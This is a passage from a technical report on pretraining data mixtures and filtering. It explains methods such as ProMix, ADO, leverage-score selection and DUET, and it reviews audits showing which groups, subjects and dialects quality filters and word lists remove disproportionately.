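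Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, applied the same method to robots and measured what each part contributes. Their data were about 9,500 recorded demonstrations from a public collection, in seven domains such as opening doors and inserting pegs. Half of the demonstrations show one task, wiping tables. They used a proxy model with 15 million trainable parameters to learn the domain weights, then trained a model with 50 million on the resulting mixture and used it to control real robots on held-out tasks.

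The method adds λ × H(p) to the objective, where H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i is the entropy of the weights. Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal. For given excess losses g_i, the best weights are proportional to e^(g_i/λ). With λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, a domain whose excess loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the other's weight, rather than all the weight.

Sima and colleagues give an example of two domains. Domain A is so noisy that no model can get its loss below 0.90, and both the proxy and the reference model have already reached that level. On domain B, the reference model has reached 0.50 and the proxy 0.60, and a loss of 0.20 is possible. With their numbers in the formula, weights based on raw loss would give A about 95% of the training, although there is nothing left to learn from it. Weights based on excess loss would give B 73%.

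They then removed each part in turn. The last column below converts their reported entropy into the number of equally weighted domains that would have the same entropy.

| How the mixture was chosen | Average success | Success in the worst domain | Equivalent number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 68.4% | 51.4% | 7 |
| ProMix without the reference model | 72.4% | 54.2% | 2.3 |
| ProMix without the entropy term | 73.8% | 48.7% | 1.4 |
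| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% | 3.5 |

Excess loss determines which domains gain weight, and the entropy term limits how much they gain. Without the entropy term, nearly all the weight moved to one domain within about 25,000 of the 100,000 steps, and the worst domain, which the method is meant to protect, did worse than with uniform weights.

ProMix's main advantage over its predecessor, Re-Mix, is that it needs less compute. Re-Mix, which runs a similar search with full-size models, reached 74.8% on average and 65.4% in the worst domain, and the confidence interval for its average overlaps with ProMix's. ProMix's search took 11 GPU-hours. By the same accounting, a full-size search would take 16 GPU-hours for the 50-million-parameter model and 192 for one with 7 billion parameters. ProMix's weights also improved results at 7 billion parameters without retuning, which supports the assumption that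 mixtures carry over from small models to large ones. But the test tasks came from the same seven domains as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a domain outside the training data.

A developer can also list tasks instead of domains. In *Task-Robust Pre-Training for Worst-Case Downstream Adaptation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) split BERT's training problem, predicting blanked-out words, into nine tasks by part of speech (verbs, nouns, adjectives and so on). They weighted each task in proportion to e^(α × loss). They prove that if the loss functions are convex (bowl-shaped) and α increases during training, the gap between the worst task's loss and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and α stayed at 1 in the experiments. A task whose loss was 0.5 higher than another's therefore got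 only about 1.6 times the weight, which is closer to ordinary averaging than to worst-case training.

Wang and colleagues tested the resulting model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It averaged 81.4, compared with 79.6 for the original BERT and 79.3 for a version with the same nine tasks and no reweighting. The largest gain was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. BERT had done worst on this test, scoring 52.2, compared with 54.4 for the version without reweighting and 61.4 for the one with it. The reweighted model scored below the original BERT on four of the eight tests but below the version without reweighting on only one, so splitting the words by part of speech probably caused most of those losses. None of the GLUE tests was among the nine tasks, so the results are some evidence that preparing for the worst case on a list can help with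 tasks outside it, though each model also received further training on every test's own examples.

### Following the speed of learning

Group DRO gives more weight to domains where the model is behind. In *Adaptive Data Optimization*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead give more weight to domains where the next example will teach the model most. They argue against choosing data by its effect on a fixed set of tests, the method the Olmo 3 team and Poolside used. They reason that a foundation model is supposed to serve all reasonable tasks, and a mixture tuned to a few may fit those at the expense of the rest. They also want to avoid small proxy models. They cite an estimate of 760 GPU-hours for one round of DoReMi's proxy training, and found that mixtures computed with proxy models are sensitive to details such as the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

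Their method, ADO, runs while the full-size model is training. For each domain it fits a curve to the losses so far,

predicted loss after n examples = ε + β × n^(−α)

where ε is the level below which the loss is not expected to fall. The slope of this curve shows how much the next example should reduce the loss:

expected reduction per example = (1/n) × α × (current loss − ε)

Suppose the current losses are 1.4 on code and 3.3 on dialogue, the fitted floors are 0.8 and 2.9, and the values of α are 0.2 and 0.1. The expected reduction is then proportional to 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.8) = 0.12 for code and 0.1 × (3.3 − 2.9) = 0.04 for dialogue. An example of code should therefore reduce the loss three times as much as an example of dialogue, even though dialogue has the higher loss.

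A domain's loss can also fall because the model has learned something useful from other domains. ADO therefore weights each domain by a credit score, which is higher for domains that have recently supplied more of the data. It smooths the domains' shares over time and keeps each one above a minimum. It also refits the curves at regular intervals, so they only have to be accurate a short way ahead.

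Jiang and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. They report that ADO performed comparably to or better than earlier methods on common benchmarks, had lower loss on two other web datasets, and added less than 0.4% to training time at the largest size. A comparison on code from GitHub shows why the floor matters. With a 124-million-parameter model, ADO reached a loss of 1.40, while an earlier method that favored high-loss domains without subtracting a floor reached 1.54.

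ADO does not specify any tasks, but it still has a target in the sense of this report because it treats a given reduction in loss as equally valuable in every domain. Users may not value the domains equally. Chen and colleagues' survey describes two other methods, Velocitune and GRAPE, that also track how fast a model learns each domain, but they give more weight to the slowest domains, while ADO favors the fastest. ADO uses computing more efficiently if all domains matter equally, but the other two are safer if users will depend on a domain that the model learns slowly. Curators cannot tell from the training data which case applies.

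### Selecting for variety

All the methods described so far need someone to divide the data into domains or tasks. A developer can avoid this by choosing documents that differ from those already chosen. The reasoning is that a more varied training set is more likely to contain what users turn out to need.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space. They then score each candidate against the documents selected so far:

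leverage score = Σ z_i² / (s_i + λ)

Here i indexes the main directions of the selected set, s_i is the share of that set lying along direction i, z_i is the candidate's component along it, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 90% of the selected set lies along one direction and 10% along another, a document pointing entirely along the common direction scores about 1.1 and one pointing along the rare direction scores 10. A document pointing in a direction that no selected document covers has a very large score, close to 1/λ. Ma and colleagues prove that the score equals the proportional increase in a measure of the volume that the selected documents span.

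The algorithm works through the pool in batches of 1,024. It selects a few documents from each batch at random, scores the others, adds the highest-scoring ones, updates the s_i, and repeats until it has the required share. Leverage scores took three hours to process one web crawl, while DiSF, an older method with the same aim, took 217 hours because it recalculated a large matrix for every candidate.

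Ma and colleagues compared this with the quality classifier that Li and colleagues used, training 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each. Accuracy is an average over seven tests of general language understanding. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts code, and lower is better.

| Web data, with no separate code data | Bits per byte on code | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
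| Leverage scores, top 40% | 2.56 | 48.9% |
| Quality classifier, top 40% | 2.67 | 50.2% |
| Random sample | 2.73 | 47.7% |

Models trained on the quality-filtered data had the best general accuracy but predicted code 4% worse than those trained on the varied data. When 30% of the training data came from a dedicated code collection, the gap shrank to 2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter discards too many pages related to code, and describe this as a collapse of diversity. "Collapse" is a strong word, because the filtered data still led to better code prediction than a random sample did, so the filter lost only part of a possible improvement. Developers who are unsure how much their users will need code would still want to know about this loss, since the general tests would have shown only that the filter worked.

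*Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures the diversity of a set of documents by how training on them would change a model, instead of by their meaning. It calculates each document's gradient, the change to the parameters that training on it would call for, using the last two layers of a small language model. A set's diversity score is m if its gradients spread evenly over m unrelated directions, and 1 if they all point the same way. The score depends on the whole set, so it can't be calculated one document at a time. Instead, Spokes gives every document a weight, adjusts all the weights together to raise the score, and keeps the documents with the highest weights. It can also add a quality score to the objective.

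Lee and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on half of each of two web datasets, DCLM and the less strictly filtered FineWeb, and averaged ten tests:

| How the half was chosen | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| For diversity | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| For quality | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| For both | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Selecting for diversity alone adds half a point or less. On DCLM, this gain comes almost entirely from HellaSwag, which rose by 3.7 points, while the changes on the other nine tests nearly canceled out. Selecting for quality alone did poorly on FineWeb because of one test, BoolQ, where accuracy fell from 64.1% to 49.5%. Without BoolQ, it beats a random half of the data by about a point, and selecting for both quality and diversity adds about another half point. The gain from combining the two appears on both datasets and is better supported than the gain from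 diversity alone.

Selecting for variety can also favor bad data when the pool is dirty, because corrupted text and spam can be unusual too. Ma and colleagues removed duplicates and applied rule-based filters before selecting anything, and DCLM had already been through a strict pipeline. What counts as different also depends on the model that produces the embeddings or gradients. If it represents two dialects in almost the same way, the method may not keep both.

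### Learning the target from feedback

Some developers can release a model, find out how well it does, and train it again. *DUET* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2025) considers a chatbot whose conversations are encrypted, so the developer never sees what users write and receives only a noisy overall score, such as their average rating. DUET searches for a good mixture of data domains with Bayesian optimization, a search technique designed to need few trials, and uses a separate method to select examples within each domain.

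Suppose the developer is fine-tuning a chatbot on 10,000 examples of code and dialogue. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) In earlier rounds, dialogue made up 20%, 50% and 80% of the examples, and users rated 40%, 30% and 34% of conversations as poor. The next round goes as follows:

1. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the result for every mixture not yet tried, along with its uncertainty, which is larger further away from the mixtures already tried. Say it predicts 29% poor ratings, give or take 1, for 55% dialogue; 30%, give or take 3, for 65%; and 38%, give or take 5, for 95%.
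2. DUET subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimate and picks the lowest result. With a multiple of 2, the three candidates come to 27, 24 and 28, so it picks 65% dialogue. The 55% mixture has the better estimate, but there is more to learn from trying 65%.
3. It draws 6,500 examples of dialogue and 3,500 of code. Examples with higher influence scores, which estimate how much an example affects a model trained on its domain, have a higher chance of selection. The developer can calculate these scores in advance because they don't depend on the users.
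4. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on these examples, releases it, and finds that users rate 28% of conversations as poor. This result joins the other three, and the next round begins.

Step 3 involves chance, so the developer can draw several sets of examples for the same mixture and keep the one that leads to the best score. Chen and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the expected distance from the best set shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of sets drawn, but each set requires another fine-tuning run and another trial with users. They also prove that the search converges on the best mixture as the rounds continue. In their fine-tuning experiments, which included tasks from outside the training domains, DUET did better than DoReMi and several other methods. Part of its advantage over DoReMi must come from the feedback, which DoReMi does not receive.

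DUET therefore does not solve the problem of a first release, when there are no users to give a score. Few developers could afford to repeat a full pretraining run for every round, so the method is better suited to later fine-tuning. Like usage logs, the score also reflects only people who use the current system.

### The list of domains

Except for those that select for variety, all the methods above depend on a list of possible uses that someone drew up. In the three-mixture example, M2 guarantees a loss at most 0.4 above the reference model's for any combination of code and dialogue. Suppose some users bring legal documents, on which the reference model has a loss of 2.0 and the three mixtures have losses of 2.2, 2.9 and 2.4. M2's loss is 0.9 above the reference model's on these documents, which the guarantee does not cover. If legal documents had been on the list, the worst excess losses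 would have been 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and the rule would have selected M1.

The average loss on a domain can hide poor results on part of it. A loss of 3.3 on dialogue, for example, may combine good results on customer-service transcripts with very bad ones on teenagers' messages. Most methods define domains by the source of the data, such as GitHub or Wikipedia, because that information is already available. *Topic Over Source*, a study cited in the survey by Chen and colleagues, grouped pages by topic instead and got better models with the same mixing method and training budget. Finer groups help a worst-case method find where a model is weak, but they leave fewer examples for measuring the loss in each group. Selecting for variety doesn't require a list of domains, but it can only choose from the data already in the pool.

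### Comparisons with plain mixtures

The papers that introduce these methods nearly always report that they beat simple alternatives, usually uniform sampling, which gives each domain the same share, and proportional sampling, which gives each domain a share that matches its size. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that learned mixtures usually do better, but that a mixture that works well often fails with a different model, dataset or set of domains. They still regard the two simple methods as strong baselines.

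Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who did not invent DoReMi, compared it with other methods in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from SlimPajama, which has seven domains. They included DoGE and Data Mixing Laws, which both aim for a low average loss over the domains, and three mixtures of their own. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

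| Mixture | Average perplexity over the seven domains | Average accuracy on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8.45 | 37.0% |
| DoReMi | 8.16 | 36.4% |
| Uniform | 8.09 | 35.9% |
| DoGE | 8.07 | 35.4% |
| Data Mixing Laws | 8.48 | 35.3% |
| Belenki and colleagues, for the domains | 8.04 | 35.2% |
| Belenki and colleagues, for other tests alone | 10.44 | 38.2% |
| Belenki and colleagues, for the domains and other tests | 9.26 | 38.3% |

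DoReMi beat uniform sampling by half a point and lost to proportional sampling by slightly more. Belenki and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so the comparison is not entirely neutral. They also took the DoReMi and DoGE weights from another paper, and they acknowledge that computing the weights on their own data might have given different values. Such weights transfer poorly, so this probably put both methods at a disadvantage.

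Apart from Data Mixing Laws, the mixtures with lower perplexity over the domains generally had lower accuracy on the tasks. The ten tasks are mostly questions about general knowledge, reading and common sense, and Belenki and colleagues found that loss on ordinary web pages predicted accuracy on them well, while loss on GitHub code did not. A mixture that does well on all seven domains contains less web text and more code and scientific papers, which do little to improve accuracy on these tasks. Programming tests might well have ranked the mixtures differently. The only two learned mixtures that beat proportional sampling were both chosen using the loss on four other question-answering tests to represent later use, a practice Jiang and colleagues warn against.

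Whether proportional or uniform sampling is the stronger baseline varies between datasets. Proportional sampling did better on SlimPajama, where web pages are both the largest part of the data and the most useful for the tests. In Sima and colleagues' robot experiments, it did worse, with 64.1% success against 68.4% for uniform sampling, because half of the demonstrations were of wiping tables.

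## Audits: what the filters remove

Audits measure the survival rates that the formulas above depend on. An auditor gathers documents whose authors, subjects or origins are known, runs a filter over them, and compares how much it removes from each group. The auditor needs a copy of the filter, or a description detailed enough to rebuild it, but doesn't need access to the developer's dataset.

Few web pages state who wrote them, so auditors have relied on identity terms in the text, the location of a school, authors' descriptions of themselves, and software that guesses a person's age or gender from a photograph. Auditors who search for identity terms find text about a group, much of which other people may have written, whereas those who use a school's location can find text by a group on any subject.

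### Early audits of text filters

Dodge and co-authors carried out one of the first such audits in 2021, on C4. The makers of C4 had discarded every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. Dodge and co-authors searched for 22 identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman", and compared how often the list removed pages that mentioned each. It removed pages mentioning lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people at the highest rate, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), which later applied the same search to image captions. A word list can't account for context, and sex education pages share much of their vocabulary with pornography.

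A quality classifier has no list to inspect, so an audit has to examine its scores. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier OpenAI described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The classifier learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl, and gives each document a probability of being high quality. Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. School newspapers are similar in genre across the country, and a school's ZIP code links its articles to census data on the surrounding area.

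Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, the average score was about one percentage point higher for each doubling of local home values, for each 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, and for each 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population. These small effects add up. One example is a school of 2,000 students in a fully urban county, where a typical home costs $600,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. The fitted formula puts its average score about 14 points above that of a school of 250 students in a fully rural county, where a typical home costs $75,000 and 15% of adults have degrees. But all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

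Subject matters more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces using "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those without. The regression on schools doesn't control for subject, so urban schools' advantage may come partly from what their newspapers covered.

Gururangan and colleagues also checked the classifier's scores against other standards of quality. The scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and depended far more on which question the student had answered. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. The filter measures resemblance to its chosen examples, so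 it would be little help to a developer who wanted accurate or well-written text.

### Websites whose authors describe themselves

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to ten filters and 10.3 million websites. Many sites have an "about" page on which the creator gives an occupation, a location or a line of business. Lucy and colleagues extracted these details, then ran six quality filters and four language identifiers on another page chosen at random from the same site. The filters score pages on different scales, so the researchers compared them under two policies. One removes the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and the other keeps only the highest-scoring tenth.

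| Filter | Group | Result for the group | Result for all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-style classifier, lowest tenth removed | Home inspectors | 33% removed | 10% removed |
| GPT-3-style classifier, lowest tenth removed | Real estate agents | 23% removed | 10% removed |
| Classifier for pages linked from Reddit, top tenth kept | News and media sites | 32% kept | 10% kept |
| Classifier for pages linked from Reddit, top tenth kept | Game developers | 43% kept | 10% kept |
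| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and common words | Women's fashion sites | 47% removed | about 28% removed |
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and common words | Law sites | 19% removed | about 28% removed |

Removing the lowest tenth cuts the home inspectors' share of the data by about a quarter (67% divided by 90% is 0.74). Keeping only the top tenth multiplies the game developers' share by 4.3. The same kind of classifier can therefore change a dataset slightly or drastically, depending on the cutoff. Several current pipelines keep a tenth or less.

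The filters didn't consistently favor the powerful. Nearly all of them removed organizations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even within the same subject. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organizations can pay for professional writing, but organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the quality classifiers, but a country's economic output had no significant relation to the scores of pages from that country. For quality classifiers in particular, a site's subject usually mattered more than where its author lived.

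Region had its clearest effect on language identification. CLD2, a widely used identifier, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although all of them had already passed another test for English. Lucy and colleagues found two causes in the passages responsible. Some passages were in English but full of local names of people, places and products, which the identifiers misclassified as another language. Others were in another language, because the page included a translation or switched between languages. A filter that gives the whole page one score then discards the English too. Pages from Asia still had lower English scores when the researchers controlled for subject and length.

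Dialect can have a similar effect, though none of the following filters contains a rule about it. Language identifiers, as noted earlier, are biased against African-American Vernacular English, and Hong and colleagues cite evidence that hate-speech detectors are more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive. Gururangan and colleagues cite Dodge and co-authors' finding that lists of bad words disproportionately remove text by and about minority groups.

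### Images and their captions

Filters for image data usually score how well a picture matches its caption. Most use CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and text in the same space, with matching pairs close together. Hong and colleagues audited CLIP filtering on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets, following its standard practice of keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

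Captions with terms for lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Dodge and co-authors found the same pattern with a word list, although OpenAI didn't train CLIP to detect offensive content. English captions also passed more often than captions in other languages, at 48% compared with an average of about 20%. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample before filtering, so they must account for roughly 57% of the data after filtering.

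Hong and colleagues used commercial software to estimate gender and age from the faces in the images. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, there were 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that is already less common. Their estimates for race don't follow this pattern. White faces made up two-thirds of the images but passed the filter less often than Black or Latino faces, and Asian faces passed least often.

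Software that guesses gender or race from a face makes more errors for some groups than for others. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that a group's low pass rate may have a cause other than the people shown. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites with careless captions, and a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures would then remove more of them even if it treated every face alike.

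### Style and educational value

Newer text pipelines score pages for educational value instead of resemblance to Wikipedia. The best-known such classifier produced FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the larger web dataset FineWeb. A large language model rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to predict those ratings with little enough compute to run on the whole web. The usual cutoff is 3.

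In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether such scores depend on form. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information the same. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that crossed the cutoff |
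|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |

(The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu.) The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject categories that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. If the rewriting model followed its instructions, these classifiers reject some pages because of how they present their information. An explanation in a forum reply is then less likely to pass the filter than the same explanation in an encyclopedia entry. Anyone who wants to get a text into a training set could also exploit this by restyling it.

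Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the rewriting model probably didn't follow its instructions perfectly. Organizing a rambling page into clear sections can also make it more educational, so some of the rise may reflect a real improvement.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to rate 100 of the documents by the labeling model's criteria. Three students rated each document, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below the model's. Some of the classifiers' leniency may therefore come from the ratings they learned to imitate. However, the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most when the text was rewritten, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

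### Mentions of gender and region

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also examined identity terms, using a larger set of filters. They took sentences that mention gender or regional origin from English documents in a 2024 crawl and ran four filters on them: the sexual word list from C4, a list of slurs, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the percentage of sentences each filter flagged.

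| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters over-flag marginalized groups, but in these figures only the word list shows a large gap. The slur list and the Dolma classifier flag sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people. Three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers for unsafe content while a system is in use, show the same pattern as the word list. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 68.3% of sentences about transgender people and 43.6% of sentences about cisgender people. The finished system may therefore often refuse to discuss a subject that a word list has already made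 scarce in the training data.

Stranisci and colleagues describe the base for these rates as 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. On that description, 76.8% is the word list's share of the flagged sentences about transgender people, not of all sentences about them. Over the whole crawl, the list could even remove a larger share of the sentences about cisgender people. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about each group, and the filters together flag 500 about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people. At the reported rates, the word list would flag 384 of the first and 485 of the second, which is 3.8% and 4.9% of all the sentences about each group.

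However, the published rates don't quite fit the description. If every sentence had set off at least one of the four filters, each group's four rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%. Either the denominator includes some unflagged sentences or the figures contain an error, so the gap between groups is better evidence than the rates themselves.

In the most extreme result, the word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. A rate so close to 100% might come from a batch of similar sexual adverts in the sample rather than from writing about Central America in general.

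Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including a sentence on how doctors examine warts that the Dolma classifier had flagged as toxic. Stranisci and colleagues chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so 88.5% isn't an estimate of how often filters are wrong across the web. The students agreed with each other on 85% of sentences, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

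The filters also missed harmful content. All four passed an advert for sexual webcam performers that the students marked as harmful. Of some 257,000 sentences that no filter flagged, one guardrail classed 2,948 as toxic or harmful in how they represented people. Hong and colleagues found that many images from sexually explicit websites remained in the DataComp data after both the explicit-content filter and the CLIP filter.

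### Subjects that general rules discard

Reflection AI found that standard rules would have removed at least 80% of its technical text, and Meituan, a Chinese technology company, had a similar result. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan built an English dataset of two trillion tokens. A conventional set of rules kept 32.6% of 39.1 billion web documents, while the team's revised rules kept 87.3%.

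They changed the rules after checking samples of what each one removed. The main losses they identified were in mathematics, science, engineering and code:

- One rule rejected pages on which letters made up less than 80% of the text. Formulas easily push a page below that, so they lowered the cutoff to 26%.
- They raised the limit on symbols per word from 0.1 to 0.38, for the same reason.
- They reduced the minimum length from 50 words to 25, to keep short notes that state a fact.
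- They dropped five rules altogether, including one that rejected pages made up almost entirely of bullet points and one that rejected very long texts. These had removed technical outlines and specifications.

Pages that the company's classifier labels as mathematics, science and engineering, or code now skip the rules and go straight to a filter for writing quality. The company can do this because it labels every document by subject, using 26 broad themes, before filtering. Developers who label documents only after filtering, or not at all, cannot tell which subjects the filters removed.

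Li and colleagues at Meituan take the difference in survival rates, 32.6% under conventional rules and 87.3% under their revised rules, as proof that conventional rules discard too much useful text, but survival rates alone can't prove this. Their next filter, which scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, removed 11 billion of the 34.2 billion documents that the revised rules had kept, so by their own standard much of the recovered text was poor. The remaining 23.2 billion are still nearly twice the 12.7 billion that passed the conventional rules. Their checks on samples are better evidence. They found that about 90% of the documents that the revised rules removed should have been removed.

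Removing duplicates can also delete technical documents that aren't duplicates. Some pipelines compare documents by meaning and delete one of any pair whose similarity exceeds a fixed cutoff. Different technical documents can look alike because they share so much terminology. Li and colleagues at Meituan report that a fixed cutoff was wrong 37.5% of the time in the highest band of similarity (above 0.99), as judged by a language model. They now delete a document only when it closely resembles several others, which reduced the error to 28%.

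### Fingerprints of a pipeline

An audit by group can find only the differences that someone thought to measure. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) used a test that needs no groups, adapted from a 2011 test for image collections. They trained a classifier to identify which curated dataset a passage came from. The datasets all derive from Common Crawl, so if the pipelines kept the same kinds of text in the same form, the classifier could do no better than guess. Ben-David and colleagues use a similar method to estimate how far training inputs differ from deployment inputs.

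| Datasets to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| C4, FineWeb | 87.4% | 50% |
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb | 74.8% | 33.3% |
| RefinedWeb, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu | 89.8% | 33.3% |
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb, Dolma, RedPajama-V2 | 60.7% | 20% |

The second row is the most surprising, because those three datasets use similar filtering rules and deduplication methods. People find it hard to tell which dataset a passage came from. After studying examples from C4 and FineWeb, two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% accuracy in labeling 100 new passages.

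Much of the difference lies in layout. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, classification accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. A simpler classifier using only word counts still reached 63.5%, so vocabulary differs as well. Datasets with different filters also differ in content. FineWeb-Edu has far more science and education, and datasets that went through a machine-learned filter have fewer adverts. Some of DCLM's fingerprint comes from its text extractor, which often puts blank lines between sentences, so a fingerprint isn't proof that a subject is missing.

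When a model generates text freely, it reproduces the patterns in its training data closely enough for a classifier to identify the pipeline that produced the data. Mansour and Heckel took three published models, each trained on only one of RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and generated text from each, starting from a single token. The classifier, trained only on the original datasets, identified the right dataset for 89.15% of the generated passages, compared with 89.76% of passages from the datasets themselves.

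Mansour and Heckel also trained small models of 160 million parameters on each of seven datasets and measured how well each model predicted text from the others. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new C4 text and 54.8 on DCLM text, compared with 32.3 on DCLM text for the model trained on DCLM. On Paloma, a collection that includes social media, code and academic writing, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu did worst, at 66.3, and the model trained on an equal mixture of all seven datasets did best, at 41.2. The model trained on DCLM alone came close, at 42.2, so strict filtering doesn't always make a model much worse at predicting other kinds of text. Perplexity also reflects layout, and larger models may adapt more easily to unfamiliar text.

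### The case for filtering

Few people would object to most of what a pipeline removes. Li and colleagues at Meituan started with 184.9 billion documents and had 41.4 billion left after removing exact copies. A blacklist of spam and adult websites removed another 5.5%. After also removing near-copies, they still found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that shared one template and differed only in a few values, such as salary calculators for different states. Training on all of these pages would use computing power that could go to other text.

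A high removal rate for a group can also be justified if more of its pages are of little use. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from the fashion and online-shop sites that scored badly, they found lists of product names and specifications, often written to accompany pictures. They add that some authors would rather not have their work in a training set. Auditors compare removal rates between groups and mostly don't judge individual pages, so the students' readings for Stranisci and colleagues are useful despite the small sample.

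Developers defend filtering mainly by arguing that it improves benchmark results. For example, in *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare pairs of texts for educational value, trained a smaller model to turn the comparisons into ratings, and used the ratings to select 30 billion tokens from 260 billion. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this selection did 1.8% better on average over ten tasks than one trained on a random selection, about the same gain as 50% more training would have given.

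They got this result by sampling documents with probability proportional to e^(rating/2), so a document rated two points higher was about 2.7 times as likely to enter the set. When they took only the highest-rated documents, the models excelled at some tasks and did worse at others.

The ten tasks test reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge. A filter for educational text should help with these, and a shortage of pages by home inspectors or in informal English would hardly affect the scores. The benchmark gains are therefore compatible with the removal rates, since a filter can improve the average result while leaving less text relevant to particular users. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable, and ask developers to document and justify their criteria. Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers who release a word list also publish how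 often it flags text about different groups.

### Whether the missing text matters

None of the audits by group compared models trained with and without the removed text, and a group can lose text without the model serving it any worse. Home inspectors lost 33% of their pages, while the average loss was 10%. A developer could restore their original share with an importance weight of 1.3, compared with the 9.1 needed to undo the filter in the earlier A/B example. In a crawl of billions of documents, the remaining two-thirds of their pages may well contain nearly everything the missing third did.

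But the loss may grow over a whole pipeline. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter on its own and note that developers apply several in sequence. If five filters each kept 67% of the home inspectors' pages and 90% of all pages, and their decisions were independent, 14% of the home inspectors' pages would survive, compared with 59% of all pages. The home inspectors' share of the data would fall by about three-quarters. If all five filters rejected the same pages, the last four would remove nothing more. The overlap that Mohri and colleagues measured between common filters suggests that real pipelines are often closer to the second case, but that overlap is an average over the crawl and may not hold for any particular group.

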